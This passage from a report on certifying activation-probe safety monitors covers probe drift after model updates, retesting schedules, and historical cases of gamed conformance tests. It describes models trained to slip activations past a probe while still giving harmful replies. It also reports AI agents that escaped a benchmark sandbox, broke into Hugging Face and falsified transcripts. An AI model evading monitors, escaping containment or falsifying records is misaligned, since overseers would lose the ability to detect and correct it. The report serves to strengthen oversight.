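- one QLoRA adapter, trained on a model already quantised to 4 bits.

Duan tested 84 combinations of model, monitor and update, leaving out three quantised versions of Gemma that were not available. Training five probes at each of six layers gave 2,520 cells, but these provide less independent evidence than 2,520 separate combinations would.

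| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning damaged the monitors, but merging the adapter had almost no effect on them, even though merging rewrites the model's weights and changes its hash.

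The share of cells in which AUROC fell by 0.05 or more also differed widely between monitors. It was 57.1% for personal information, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for unsafe requests with safe look-alikes. The unsafe-requests monitor stayed fairly stable even when the adapter had retrained the model's refusals, while privacy training did the most damage to the personal-information monitor. A standard therefore can't exempt an update because its training data seem unrelated to the monitor's concept, or assume that related data will break the monitor.

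### Why retrained probes recover

Duan trained new probes on the updated models, and these probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC across 42 cells. The models still represented the concepts, but in directions that the old probes no longer matched.

Suppose a probe has weights (1, 0), a harmful text has the activation (2, 0) and a harmless one has (1.5, −2). Their scores are 2 and 1.5. An update then rotates every activation by 30°, which moves the harmful text to (1.73, 1) and the harmless one to (2.30, −0.98). The old probe now scores them at 1.73 and 2.30, so it ranks the harmless text above the harmful one. A new probe with weights (0.87, 0.5) restores the original scores.

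Fine-tuning sometimes makes a concept easier to read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that new probes for truth made fewer errors on fine-tuned versions of OLMo 3 than on the base model, however many labelled examples they had.

Training a new probe requires labelled examples, but realignment does not. The developer runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, which gives pairs of activations. The developer then fits a map A that brings each new activation x′ as close as possible to its old counterpart, and keeps the original probe:

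score = w·(Ax′) + b

In the example, A would turn the activations back by 30°. One map can serve every monitor that reads the same layer, but the developer must still have the old model or its stored activations.

Duan tried this on 216 cells, and realignment repaired all 111 that needed it. The criterion was lenient, because a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. A monitor that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would have passed at 0.71. Typical results were much better, and the personal-information monitors returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

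### When the threshold fails but the ranking survives

An operator acts on flags, so it also matters whether the old threshold still works. Shire and Kim studied this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes for harmful prompts on public models of up to 9 billion parameters and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then ran each probe, with the same threshold, on the next version of its model.

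The study's main results cover 18 combinations of update and dataset, each measured at the probe's best layer. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten combinations and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when Mistral 7B went from its base version to its instruction-tuned one. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any combination, so none of the 18 monitors would count as damaged under Duan's criteria.

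| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% to 89.8% | 0.973 to 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, later preference training | 1.05 | 82.9% to 83.7% | 0.986 to 0.986 |
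| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The multiples are averages over 1,000 ways of dividing the benign prompts, so the first is higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01.

An update can raise a monitor's false positive rate without changing its AUROC. If benign scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score, benign and harmful alike, by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new benign mean and flags about 15% of benign texts. The order of the scores stays the same, so AUROC does not change.

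The detection rate rises too. If harmful scores have the same spread as benign ones but average 2 standard deviations higher, detection goes from 37% to 83% while AUROC stays at 0.92. These figures are close to the first row of the table.

The change in the last row is more dangerous. Operators would soon notice 15 times as many false alarms, but a monitor that has lost half its detection rate raises fewer flags, and operators could mistake that for a week with less to detect.

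Version numbers are a poor guide to these changes. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 sounds minor, and a standard measure of similarity between the two models' activations stayed at or above 0.993 at every layer (1 means identical), but the false-positive rate tripled. The amount of training is no better a guide. In separate tests, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a safety dataset. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target after 25 training steps and 10 times after 100. After 25 steps on general instructions, it reached only 1.6 times the target.

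### Checking and resetting the threshold

A developer can check the threshold without any new labels by keeping the benign prompts that set it and running them through the updated model. Shire and Kim tested a check that uses only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those prompts' scores before and after the update. With T as the threshold and Q(z) as the share of a normal distribution above z, the estimate is

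change in false-positive rate = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

Suppose the scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the update, with T at 2.33. After the update, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.2. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, and Q(1.53) is about 6.3%, so the estimated rise is sixfold. Counting only the change in the mean would give 3.4%, so the check needs the standard deviation as well.

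The check raises an alarm if the estimated rate has at least doubled or at least halved. Shire and Kim tried it on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. It caught 92% of the cases where the real rate had changed that much and cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2%. Comparing the number of stored prompts the monitor flagged before and after the update did about as well as the estimate, catching 94% and clearing 89%. A standard could therefore require this simpler comparison, which is easier to audit.

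If the false-positive rate has changed, the developer can reset the threshold using the stored prompts' new scores. In the nine cells with reported results, this repair brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts must resemble the traffic that the original threshold was meant for, or the new threshold will also be wrong.

Resetting the threshold does not guarantee the old detection rate. On one dataset, the probe for Mistral's base model caught 71.3% of harmful prompts. After the update, with the threshold reset to bring the false-positive rate back to 1%, it caught 62.6%. A certificate listing the earlier detection rate would no longer be accurate.

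A threshold check that uses only ordinary benign prompts can also miss a rise in false positives on hard negatives, which are safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. When Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on the main test set rose by only 17%, but the monitor flagged 2.2 times as many hard negatives. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos found a similar problem in models retrained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. Probes flagged 29% to 42% of hard negatives on the base models and 38% to 68% on the retrained models, although AUROC barely changed. A threshold check should therefore include stored hard negatives.

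### How the two studies fit together

Duan measured whether a monitor still ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, while Shire and Kim measured whether the old threshold still gives the same error rates. A monitor can fail on either measure, and each failure needs a different remedy.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, separated the two failures using artificial scores. Moving every score by the same amount left AUROC at 0.804 but cut accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the loss. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered AUROC by up to 0.13, and resetting the threshold then recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy. If AUROC has fallen, the developer will probably need to realign or retrain the probe as well as reset the threshold.

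Realignment has the opposite weakness. Shire and Kim found that it preserved AUROC but often left the false-positive rate more than 50% away from its target. With one common type of map, this happened in all nine cells of each group they tested. A realigned monitor therefore needs a new threshold, and its monitor file should include both the map and the threshold.

The studies' results still differ on how often AUROC falls. The median loss was about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's LoRA tests and 0.037 in Duan's. Shire and Kim cannot explain the difference, because the models, data and training all varied. One possible reason is that Duan gave six fixed layers equal weight, while Shire and Kim's main results use the layer where each probe worked best. AUROC fell by as much as 0.11 at some of their other layers. Duan also included the fragile personal-information monitor, which has no counterpart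 in Shire and Kim's study.

Neither study supports using the angle between the old and new directions as a shortcut. Across eight successor models, Tsatsos found no clear relationship between how far the direction for harmful requests had turned and how much AUROC changed. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt was long, turned by similar amounts.

Small angles are also hard to interpret. In Varshney's tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, two halves of the same data gave directions with a cosine of about 0.98 because of sampling noise. The 4-bit version's direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original, so it had moved by more than noise could explain. The 8-bit version's direction did not detectably move. Duan found that 4-bit quantisation rarely harms AUROC, so a real change in direction need not worsen the monitor's performance.

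### A schedule for retesting

These results support three responses to a change in the model. The lightest is to rerun the known-answer tests, the next is to check the threshold, and the heaviest is to recertify fully, running every layer of the test suite.

| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New hardware or serving software, with the same weights | Known-answer tests | A change of GPU barely affected the false-positive rate |
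| Merging an adapter that the certificate already covers | Known-answer tests | Merged and separate adapters gave nearly identical results |
| Quantisation | Threshold check | AUROC rarely fell, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold is largely untested |
| New chat template or standing instructions | Threshold check | Earlier tokens change the activations of later ones |
| Fine-tuning, including small adapters | Full recertification | AUROC often fell, and thresholds moved after only 25 steps |
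| New model version, or retraining on another model's outputs | Full recertification | False alarms can rise, or detection can halve, while AUROC stays level |
| New settings for token positions or attention | Full recertification | The update that halved detection changed both, and nobody has isolated their effect |
| Training the model against the monitor's score | Full recertification | The model can learn to avoid the monitor |

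The first row relies on a test in which Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral weights on two types of GPU. The activations matched exactly at only 1 of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer. They tested only one model and did not compare serving software, so the known-answer tests are still necessary.

Quantisation is the hardest case to classify. Duan recommends only spot checks for it, which fits the AUROC results. But some quantisation methods add small offsets to the activations, which could shift every score in the same direction without affecting AUROC. Until someone measures this on real monitors, a threshold check is a sensible minimum.

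The last row needs its own rule because ordinary retesting might miss the problem. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes models trained to lower a fixed probe's score. They learned to move their activations across the probe's boundary while still producing mostly harmful replies. For such a model, the tester should use fresh cases and examine the model's replies.

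A threshold check could have four steps:

1. The tester runs stored benign prompts, hard negatives and labelled harmful cases through the updated model, with the old threshold.
2. If every error rate stays within a margin fixed in advance, the tester adds the new model's hash to the certificate.
3. If only the false-positive rate has moved too far, the developer resets the threshold and the tester repeats the first step on separate cases.
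4. If AUROC or the detection rate has fallen too far, the monitor needs full recertification.

The stored set has to be large enough to measure the rate being checked, as in the original test. The check should also use the operator's actual false-positive rate. Shire and Kim found ten cells in which the rate at least doubled with a 1% target, but in five of them it less than doubled with a 5% target.

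The evidence does not yet seem to justify a lighter rule for the later stages of training, although some of it supports one. In four preference-training and reinforcement-learning steps on OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, the false-positive rate stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its earlier value. Tsatsos found that models trained only with reinforcement learning had almost the same activations as their base models. But the damage from Duan's adapters occurred in models that had already been through such training. A standards body could reconsider once it has results from more model families.

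Full recertification takes less work when the concept is a property of the text, because the tester can reuse the labelled cases. But a monitor for lying needs newly labelled replies from each version of the model, and companies that release a version every few weeks may not finish recertification in time. The standard could let them release the new version after a threshold check, with a provisional certificate and a fixed deadline for the remaining tests.

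A company with many monitors could first test those most likely to fail. Duan trained a predictor on facts available before the update, such as the monitor's layer and original accuracy. For an unfamiliar type of update, its ranking of the damage correlated at 0.72 with the real ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best simple lookup table. Duan recommends using the predictor only to decide what to test first.

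## How conformance tests have been gamed

Retesting a monitor after each update protects buyers only if a pass reflects how the monitor works in ordinary use. Software companies have used, or allegedly used, four methods to pass a test without giving buyers what they expected from a pass, and a monitor's developer could use any of them. A product can contain the answers to known test items. A company can submit a different product from the one it sells. Software can recognise the test and behave differently during it. A product can also meet the wording of a requirement and still be of little use.

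### Memorising the test items

Under a 2009 law, the US government paid healthcare providers to use certified software for patients' records. To get a certificate, a vendor had to declare that its product met the criteria and pass an accredited independent certifier's tests. eClinicalWorks, one of the country's largest vendors, passed. In 2017 the company and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a lawsuit over that certificate and over alleged kickbacks to customers.

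The certification criteria for electronic health records software required it to retrieve any drug code from a complete database. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the government alleged that one vendor typed only the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its software. It also alleged that in some situations the product did not reliably record orders for scans or check for drug interactions. The settlement ended the case without a finding of liability.

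Independent testing could miss a typed-in list of 16 codes because the list gives the same answers as a full database when the test covers only those known codes. One extra code chosen by the tester would probably have exposed the difference. If the database held 10,000 codes, a product with only 16 of them would have a 0.16% chance of containing one picked at random.

A compiler can also be tuned to a specific test. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is an industry group that publishes benchmarks for comparing computers. In a notice later added to a Dell server's result, SPEC (2023) ruled that Intel's compiler had applied a speed-up that relied on prior knowledge of one benchmark's code and data and had "narrow applicability". Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC added the notice to more than 2,600 results,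 and cites an estimate that the speed-up could raise a system's overall score by 9%.

The overall score is the geometric mean of ten benchmark scores, so making one benchmark f times as fast multiplies the overall score by f^(1/10). For the overall score to rise by 9%, that benchmark has to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰). A buyer who saw only the overall score could mistake this for a modest improvement on all ten benchmarks.

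SPEC objected to the compiler, not to how Dell ran the test. A monitor's developer could end up in the same position by buying training data that happened to include the test prompts.

Training a monitor on the test prompts, by accident or on purpose, would greatly inflate its score. A linear probe that reads 4,096 numbers can separate up to 4,097 examples however they are labeled, unless the activations line up in an unusual way. A probe trained on 1,000 public test cases could therefore score perfectly on them without learning anything general about deception.

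A standard can use hidden test cases to detect monitors that have been tuned to the public ones. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the public deceptive cases but only 70% of 200 hidden ones. The 95% confidence interval for the hidden cases runs from about 63% to 76%, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The comparison is fair only if both sets are equally difficult. A standards body can arrange this by writing one large pool of cases and choosing at random which to publish.

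The main cost of hidden test cases is paying people to write and label them. They also become less effective with repeated use, because a developer who can resubmit a monitor many times learns a little from each result, so the standard would have to limit the number of attempts. If the model is closed, the hidden prompts may have to pass through the company's servers, and the company could keep copies.

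The body therefore has to replace cases regularly, which is also expensive. SPEC's committee evaluated more than 70 candidate applications for the benchmarks it released in May and selected 38 (SPEC, 2026). Benchmarks carried over from the 2017 version have new workloads or newer source code, and SPEC has no formula for converting old scores into new ones. For three months of the changeover, companies that submit results from the old version must also submit results from the new one. A similar overlap for monitors would let buyers compare how the same product performs on both sets of cases.

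SPEC also bans "benchmark specials", which are techniques tuned so narrowly to a benchmark that they could not reasonably be expected to help independently written programs. Under SPEC's 2026 rules, a company can defend a technique by showing that it makes at least one independent real-world program more than 1.75% faster, comparing the median of ten runs with and without it. A tester could test a suspicious part of a monitor the same way. If a monitor has a special rule for the invented company names in a test suite, switching off the rule will lower its detection rate only on that suite.

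### Submitting a different product

NextGen, another vendor of health records software, agreed in July 2023 to pay $31 million to settle allegations about its certificate and about kickbacks. Its product had passed tests at an accredited independent laboratory and then received a certificate from an accredited independent body.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million* alleges that NextGen relied on an auxiliary product designed only to perform the test scripts. The department's *Settlement Agreement* describes this as a temporary version of a separate NextGen product, whose role the company did not disclose to the certifier. The software customers later received allegedly could not record vital signs as required or calculate body mass index correctly. NextGen denied the allegations and, as Commins (2023) reported, said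 it had settled to avoid lengthy and costly litigation. This case also ended without a finding of liability.

The laboratory and the certifier were independent of NextGen, but they examined what NextGen gave them. The programme required vendors to identify any other software their product relied on, a rule that catches honest mistakes but does little to stop a company from deliberately leaving something out. Comparing the tested software with a customer's copy would have been a stronger check.

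A company could do the same with a monitor by certifying it with one threshold and deploying it with another. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a threshold of 2.33 flagged 1% of harmless texts and 37% of harmful ones. Suppose that after certification the company raises the threshold to 3.09 to reduce its reviewers' workload. False alarms fall to 0.1%, but the monitor now catches only 14% of harmful texts, while its certificate still lists 37%.

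A tester could discover the new threshold by comparing the monitor file's certified hash with a hash of the file in use. Some changes would escape this check:

| Change after certification | Effect | Does the monitor file's hash reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | The monitor misses more harmful texts | Yes |
| Compressed version of the model | Any score may shift | Only alongside a hash of the running model |
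| No second-stage language model | Both error rates may change | Only if the file specifies the second stage |
| Monitoring one conversation in ten | Detection falls to about a tenth | No |
| Nobody reads the flags | The monitor prevents nothing | No |

Hashing takes almost no compute, but the paperwork is a burden. Even a sensible change to the threshold would require an amended certificate, and an operator under attack may need to change the threshold within hours. The standard could allow emergency changes if the operator reports them promptly.

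Hash checks also depend on honest reporting. A company willing to submit a different product for testing could also record the certified hash while running something else. The tester can guard against this by sending a text through the live service and comparing the score with the one the certified monitor gives.

If a company tests a system before release and then learns that the finished version will be more than 1.75% slower overall, SPEC requires it to publish a new result. Once the system is on sale, SPEC only encourages doing so. A monitor standard would need a stricter rule, since operators can change a monitor at any time after deployment.

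### Recognising the test

In 2003, many buyers compared graphics cards by their scores on 3DMark03, a program that draws a series of game-like scenes. Futuremark, which made the program, published an *Audit Report* (2003) identifying eight ways in which Nvidia's drivers detected parts of the test and changed how they drew them. In one scene, the driver left out the sky just beyond the camera's normal view. Members of Futuremark's partner programme noticed because their version of the test let them move the camera freely, and the sky ended abruptly when they turned it.

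Futuremark then altered the test's code without changing the work it required. In most cases, a change as small as swapping two registers, the slots that hold numbers during a calculation, was enough to stop the driver from recognising the test. One Nvidia card's score fell from 5,806 to 4,679, so recognising the test had raised the score by about 24%. The score of a card from Nvidia's rival ATI fell by 1.9%. According to The Register's *ATI admits it 'optimised' drivers for 3DMark 03*, ATI admitted tuning its driver for the test and promised to remove the changes.

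Futuremark soon withdrew its accusation against Nvidia. The Register's *FutureMark* (2003) quotes a joint statement in which Futuremark called the driver's design "an application specific optimisation and not a cheat". The article suggests that Futuremark could not risk antagonising Nvidia, which earlier that year had left the partner programme whose members helped to fund 3DMark.

There was a technical case for the new description, because the two companies' chips calculated at different levels of precision and no single version of the test suited both. That could justify replacing some calculations with others better suited to Nvidia's chips, but not leaving out the sky, an omission that worked only because the driver's developers knew where the camera would point.

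Altering the test solved the problem only briefly. Tom's Hardware found that a later Nvidia driver had reactivated the optimisations Futuremark had disabled. The same model of card's score rose from 4,729 points to 5,715, although other improvements in the driver may account for part of the increase.

The software around a monitor could recognise test texts by their hashes, or a tester's account by its unusual traffic. It could then lower the monitor's threshold or call a slower, more accurate classifier. Similarly, under SPEC's rules, software that tunes programs as they run may not identify a benchmark by its file name, size, checksum or symbols.

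To catch a monitor that recognizes the test cases, a tester can reword them, change the names in them and send them from a new account. But rewording a text changes the model's activations, so even a monitor that isn't built to game the test will score differently. The tester therefore needs other monitors for comparison, as Futuremark had other companies' graphics cards. If most monitors catch one or two percentage points fewer of the reworded cases and one catches 20 points fewer, the tester should investigate that one. People also have to check that each reworded case still has the right label, which makes frequent rewording expensive.

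### Meeting only the letter of the standard

A product can pass a conformance test honestly and still disappoint its buyers. The POSIX standards specify the services that an operating system provides to programs, to make programs easier to move between systems. In the 1990s, many US agencies had to buy systems that met a federal version of the first part of POSIX. Microsoft's Windows NT passed the official tests by using a separate component to run POSIX programs.

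Microsoft's *POSIX Compatibility* acknowledges that POSIX programs on Windows NT had no direct access to networking or graphics. InformIT later called NT's POSIX component "close to useless" and judged that Microsoft had included it to meet a formal requirement. When a supplier won a Coast Guard contract with Windows NT, two competitors protested that the system did not meet all the mandatory requirements. A federal appeals board rejected the protest, according to Route Fifty's *NT is Posix-compliant, GSBCA decides; ruling raises questions* (1995).

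Whether Microsoft gamed anything is debatable. The federal standard covered only basic services, and a consultant in Route Fifty's *Considering the move to NT?* (1995) said many programmers found the standard "not terribly useful" by itself on any system. The mistake was to assume that a POSIX certificate meant a system could run an agency's existing Unix programs. Martha Gray, who administered the tests at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), worried that many procurement managers did not understand the difference.

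The sample concept entry described earlier, known-falsehood 1.0, excludes omissions. A company could certify a monitor for that concept and advertise it as "certified deception detection", although the monitor would not be required to flag the car seller who never mentions the brakes. A company could also run a certified monitor on all its traffic and leave the flags unread.

The standard could require every advertisement that mentions the certificate to name the exact concept, its main exclusions, and the languages and kinds of conversation tested. Buyers can also ask for more than the minimum. Route Fifty's *Microsoft aims to fix up NT for buyers of Posix* (1996) describes Air Force and NASA purchases, worth a combined $3 billion, that required a broader certificate from an industry consortium. Broader requirements need more tests, which someone has to fund. NIST could not certify products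 for the next part of POSIX, partly because of budget problems.

### Raw scores and checks in the field

SPEC does not employ independent auditors, and it states openly in its rules that it assumes testers are honest. It relies partly on competitors to check results. If a company publicises a result, any SPEC member can request the raw data file. The company must supply the file within ten working days, and it then becomes public. The rules give the example of a firm that advertises a score of 1,000. A rival obtains the file, discovers that the firm used 50 chips, and can point out that its own machine scored 999 with 25.

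A monitor's developer could likewise publish the score for every test case so that competitors could recalculate the error rates. If the cases are hidden, the developer could identify them by number instead of publishing their texts. If the texts are public, the scores would show attackers which harmful requests the monitor misses, so the certifying body might have to delay publication until the monitor is out of use.

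You also can't tell from raw scores how a product achieved them. Nobody could have identified the compiler's special treatment from the scores in the Dell result. The server ran the affected benchmark 28.4 times as fast as the reference machine, and it ran another benchmark, which SPEC did not question, 25.8 times as fast.

Checks in the field would test the monitor as customers encounter it. The score records described earlier make this possible without giving the tester access to the model:

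1. At the end of each day, the operator sends the certifying body a hash of that day's score records.
2. The tester sends hidden harmful and harmless messages through ordinary customer accounts.
3. Some weeks later, the tester picks the days that matter and requests all the records for them.
4. The tester confirms that the records match the daily hashes, finds its own messages by their text hashes, and compares the flags with the certified error rates.

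The daily hash prevents the operator from rewriting its records after learning which days the tester chose. The records contain hashes instead of messages, so the operator can hand over a full day's records without revealing most conversations.

Suppose the certificate gives a detection rate of 80%, but the live monitor flags only 65 of 100 harmful messages like those in the original test. The 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 74%, so the monitor is probably performing worse than certified. Cheating could explain the drop, but so could an unreported update to the model. Training may also change the monitored model's activations, a problem that software suites did not face. Whatever the cause, the certificate would no longer describe the live service accurately.

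Field checks need the operator's consent in advance, because requests for harmful content break most services' rules. The operator must not know which accounts the tester will use, and the tester must not publish anything harmful that the model produces. A few hundred planted messages are also too few to estimate a low false-positive rate precisely.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

People who used or worked with the software brought both health-records cases. A software technician who had worked for a New York City agency brought one, and two health professionals at a facility that used NextGen's product brought the other. They sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the US government's behalf and share in any money recovered. The technician received about $30 million, or 19% of the settlement in that case, and the health professionals received $5.58 million,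 or 18% of theirs.

Users are less likely to expose a faulty monitor. A nurse can see that a blood pressure reading is missing from the screen, but someone deceived by a model gets no sign that a monitor should have flagged the deception. The operator's engineers and reviewers are better placed to notice, but they have more to lose by speaking up. A standard could require each certified company to give staff a confidential way to contact the certifying body, and to promise not to punish anyone who uses it.

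Rewards are harder to copy. The False Claims Act applied because the government had paid providers for using certified software, so there was public money to recover. A voluntary standard for monitors would have no such money to recover unless public agencies made certification a condition of payment. The certifying body could still withdraw a certificate, publish the reason and charge a penalty set out in its contract with the company.

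The speed of a penalty matters as much as its size. NextGen's case concerned payments for 2014 to 2017, the whistleblowers sued in 2018, and the settlement came in 2023. A language model and its monitor would probably have been retired years before such a settlement. SPEC's notice cost Intel no money, but it appeared on every affected result, where a buyer comparing servers would see it.

Penalties can also apply to individuals and include closer supervision. Three founders of eClinicalWorks shared liability for nearly all of that settlement, and a developer and two project managers paid smaller sums. The company also had to hire an outside organisation for five years to assess its software quality controls and report twice a year. Under a voluntary standard, however, a company that fears harsh penalties can avoid them by not applying for a certificate.

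### Open suites and secret ones

Anyone can inspect an open suite, including people with a reason to find its faults. NIST's Roger Martin gave the example of a POSIX test that could wrongly fail a system for displaying shades of grey, because the test did not recognise them as a form of black and white. A vendor can contest such a result only if it knows what the test did. Futuremark also argued that cheating was easier to expose in its tools than in the tests built into commercial games, whose makers rarely let outsiders see their code.

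Secret cases are much harder to memorise, but labelling errors in them can last longer. If 5% of the cases labelled deceptive are actually honest, a perfect monitor will appear to catch only 95% of deception, and its developer would have no way to find the errors. Developers would also have to trust the certifying body not to favour anyone or leak the cases to a competitor.

Tests of whether a tool reads activations correctly can avoid this choice. If the reference model is open, a tester can pick new texts on the day of the test and compute the correct activations from the published weights. The test code and tolerance can be public, because knowing them does not help a developer prepare answers for texts nobody has chosen yet.

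Detection tests need human labels, so fresh cases cost more. The standards body could publish the labelling rules and a set of practice cases, keep the current test cases secret, and release each one after retiring it. With 2,000 secret cases and 500 replacements every six months, each case would stay in use for two years. Developers could check the retired cases against their own scores and challenge any labels they think are wrong. If a correction changed an error rate on a certificate still in force, the body would have to amend that certificate.

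## Who would test closed models, and whether it is too early

Anyone can compute the correct activations for an open reference model from its published weights, but the activations of a closed model such as Claude Mythos 5.2 exist only on machines its developer controls. Almost every test in the suite requires activations, so the developer decides whether anyone else can check the monitor.

Developers guard activations partly because activations can reveal weights. Suppose one component multiplies a vector of 4,096 numbers by a square matrix. Someone with 4,096 independent pairs of input and output vectors can solve for every entry in that matrix. A 1,000-token text supplies up to 1,000 pairs, so about five texts would be enough, ignoring rounding error. A monitor that reads one point in the residual stream exposes much less, but a competitor could still use those activations to help train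 a copy.

A standard could deal with this in four ways:

| Arrangement | What an outsider can confirm | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the suite and submits logs | The error rates follow from the scores | The scores came from the named model and monitor |
| An accredited tester works on site | The readings and error rates at the time of the visit | The live service uses the same model and settings |
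| The tester sends code to run remotely | The test code is the tester's own | The company ran it on the named model |
| The tester uses reference models only | The tool reads activations correctly on open models | Everything about the closed model |

### Logs from the developer

Submitting logs, as Vulkan vendors do, is the cheapest option, but outsiders could not repeat the tests on a closed model.

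Adding activations to the logs would not help much, because a developer can construct an activation to fit any score. The toy probe, with weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4), scores the activation (2, −1, 0.5) at 0.5. To raise the score by 1, the developer adds w divided by its squared length, 0.89. The result is about (2.90, −0.66, 0.05), which scores 1.5. An auditor could check the arithmetic but could not confirm that the model produced the vector.

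Spot checks are a better safeguard. If a developer had falsified 5% of the scores, a tester who picked 60 cases at random and watched the developer rerun them would find at least one false score about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The tester would still have to visit the developer, but only briefly.

### Testers on site

OpenAI has begun to let outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols for this work cover a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviours such as deception and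 manipulation. This review will not test whether an activation monitor conforms to a standard.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

Testers can work on site and still not see a model's activations. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation that followed. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators could not run the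 main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry notes that the word "activation" never appears in METR's 91-page report. An agreement for on-site testing would therefore have to list the hook points that the tester may read and require the model to stay available until the work is finished.

Finding independent testers is also difficult, because few organisations have the skills for this work and AI companies want those skills too. Anthropic backs Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Accreditation would add a check by a body that neither the tester nor the developer controls.

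### Sending code to the model

A tester could also send the test to the model and receive only the results. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a working system of this kind for open models. NNsight is the library introduced earlier, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service that runs large models for researchers. An experiment has four steps:

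1. The researcher writes code that names the activations to read or change.
2. NNsight converts the code into an intervention graph, which lists the operations and where they attach to the model's computation.
3. NDIF runs the graph together with a model that it has already loaded.
4. The researcher receives only the values that the code marked for saving.

In a monitor test, the graph could read the activation, apply the probe and return a single score. Speed should not be a serious obstacle. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, running models remotely added a roughly constant delay regardless of model size, and it was faster than loading a private copy for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

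NDIF does not offer closed models, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it "technically feasible" for companies to support the approach while keeping their weights secret. Those companies would have to change some of NDIF's rules. NDIF gives users a copy of the parameters to work with, which protects the shared model from alteration but would not keep the weights secret. Users also download an outline of the model before they send a request. A company that did not want to reveal its architecture could offer a few standard hook points instead.

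A company that returns only scores can still leak activations if testers choose their own probes. Three probes with weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and no constant would score the toy activation at 2, −1 and 0.5, which together are the whole vector. In the same way, 4,096 probes would reveal an activation of 4,096 numbers. The company could prevent this by accepting only the monitor file under test, identified by its hash, but then the tester couldn't try the random directions and other controls described earlier. As a compromise, the company could allow a small, fixed number of control probes.

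The tester also has to trust that the company ran the code on the right model. Comparing the test replies with those from the public service would expose a crude substitution, but not a slightly modified version. Hardware that signs a record of the files it has loaded could provide stronger evidence, if the tester trusts the hardware and knows the hash of the right model's files.

### Reference models only

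Testing only on open models requires nothing from the developers of closed models. This approach suits a company that sells monitoring software, because the tests can show that the software reads the right activations and that its training procedure produces a working probe on several models. The tests provide little evidence about a closed model, which needs its own probe.

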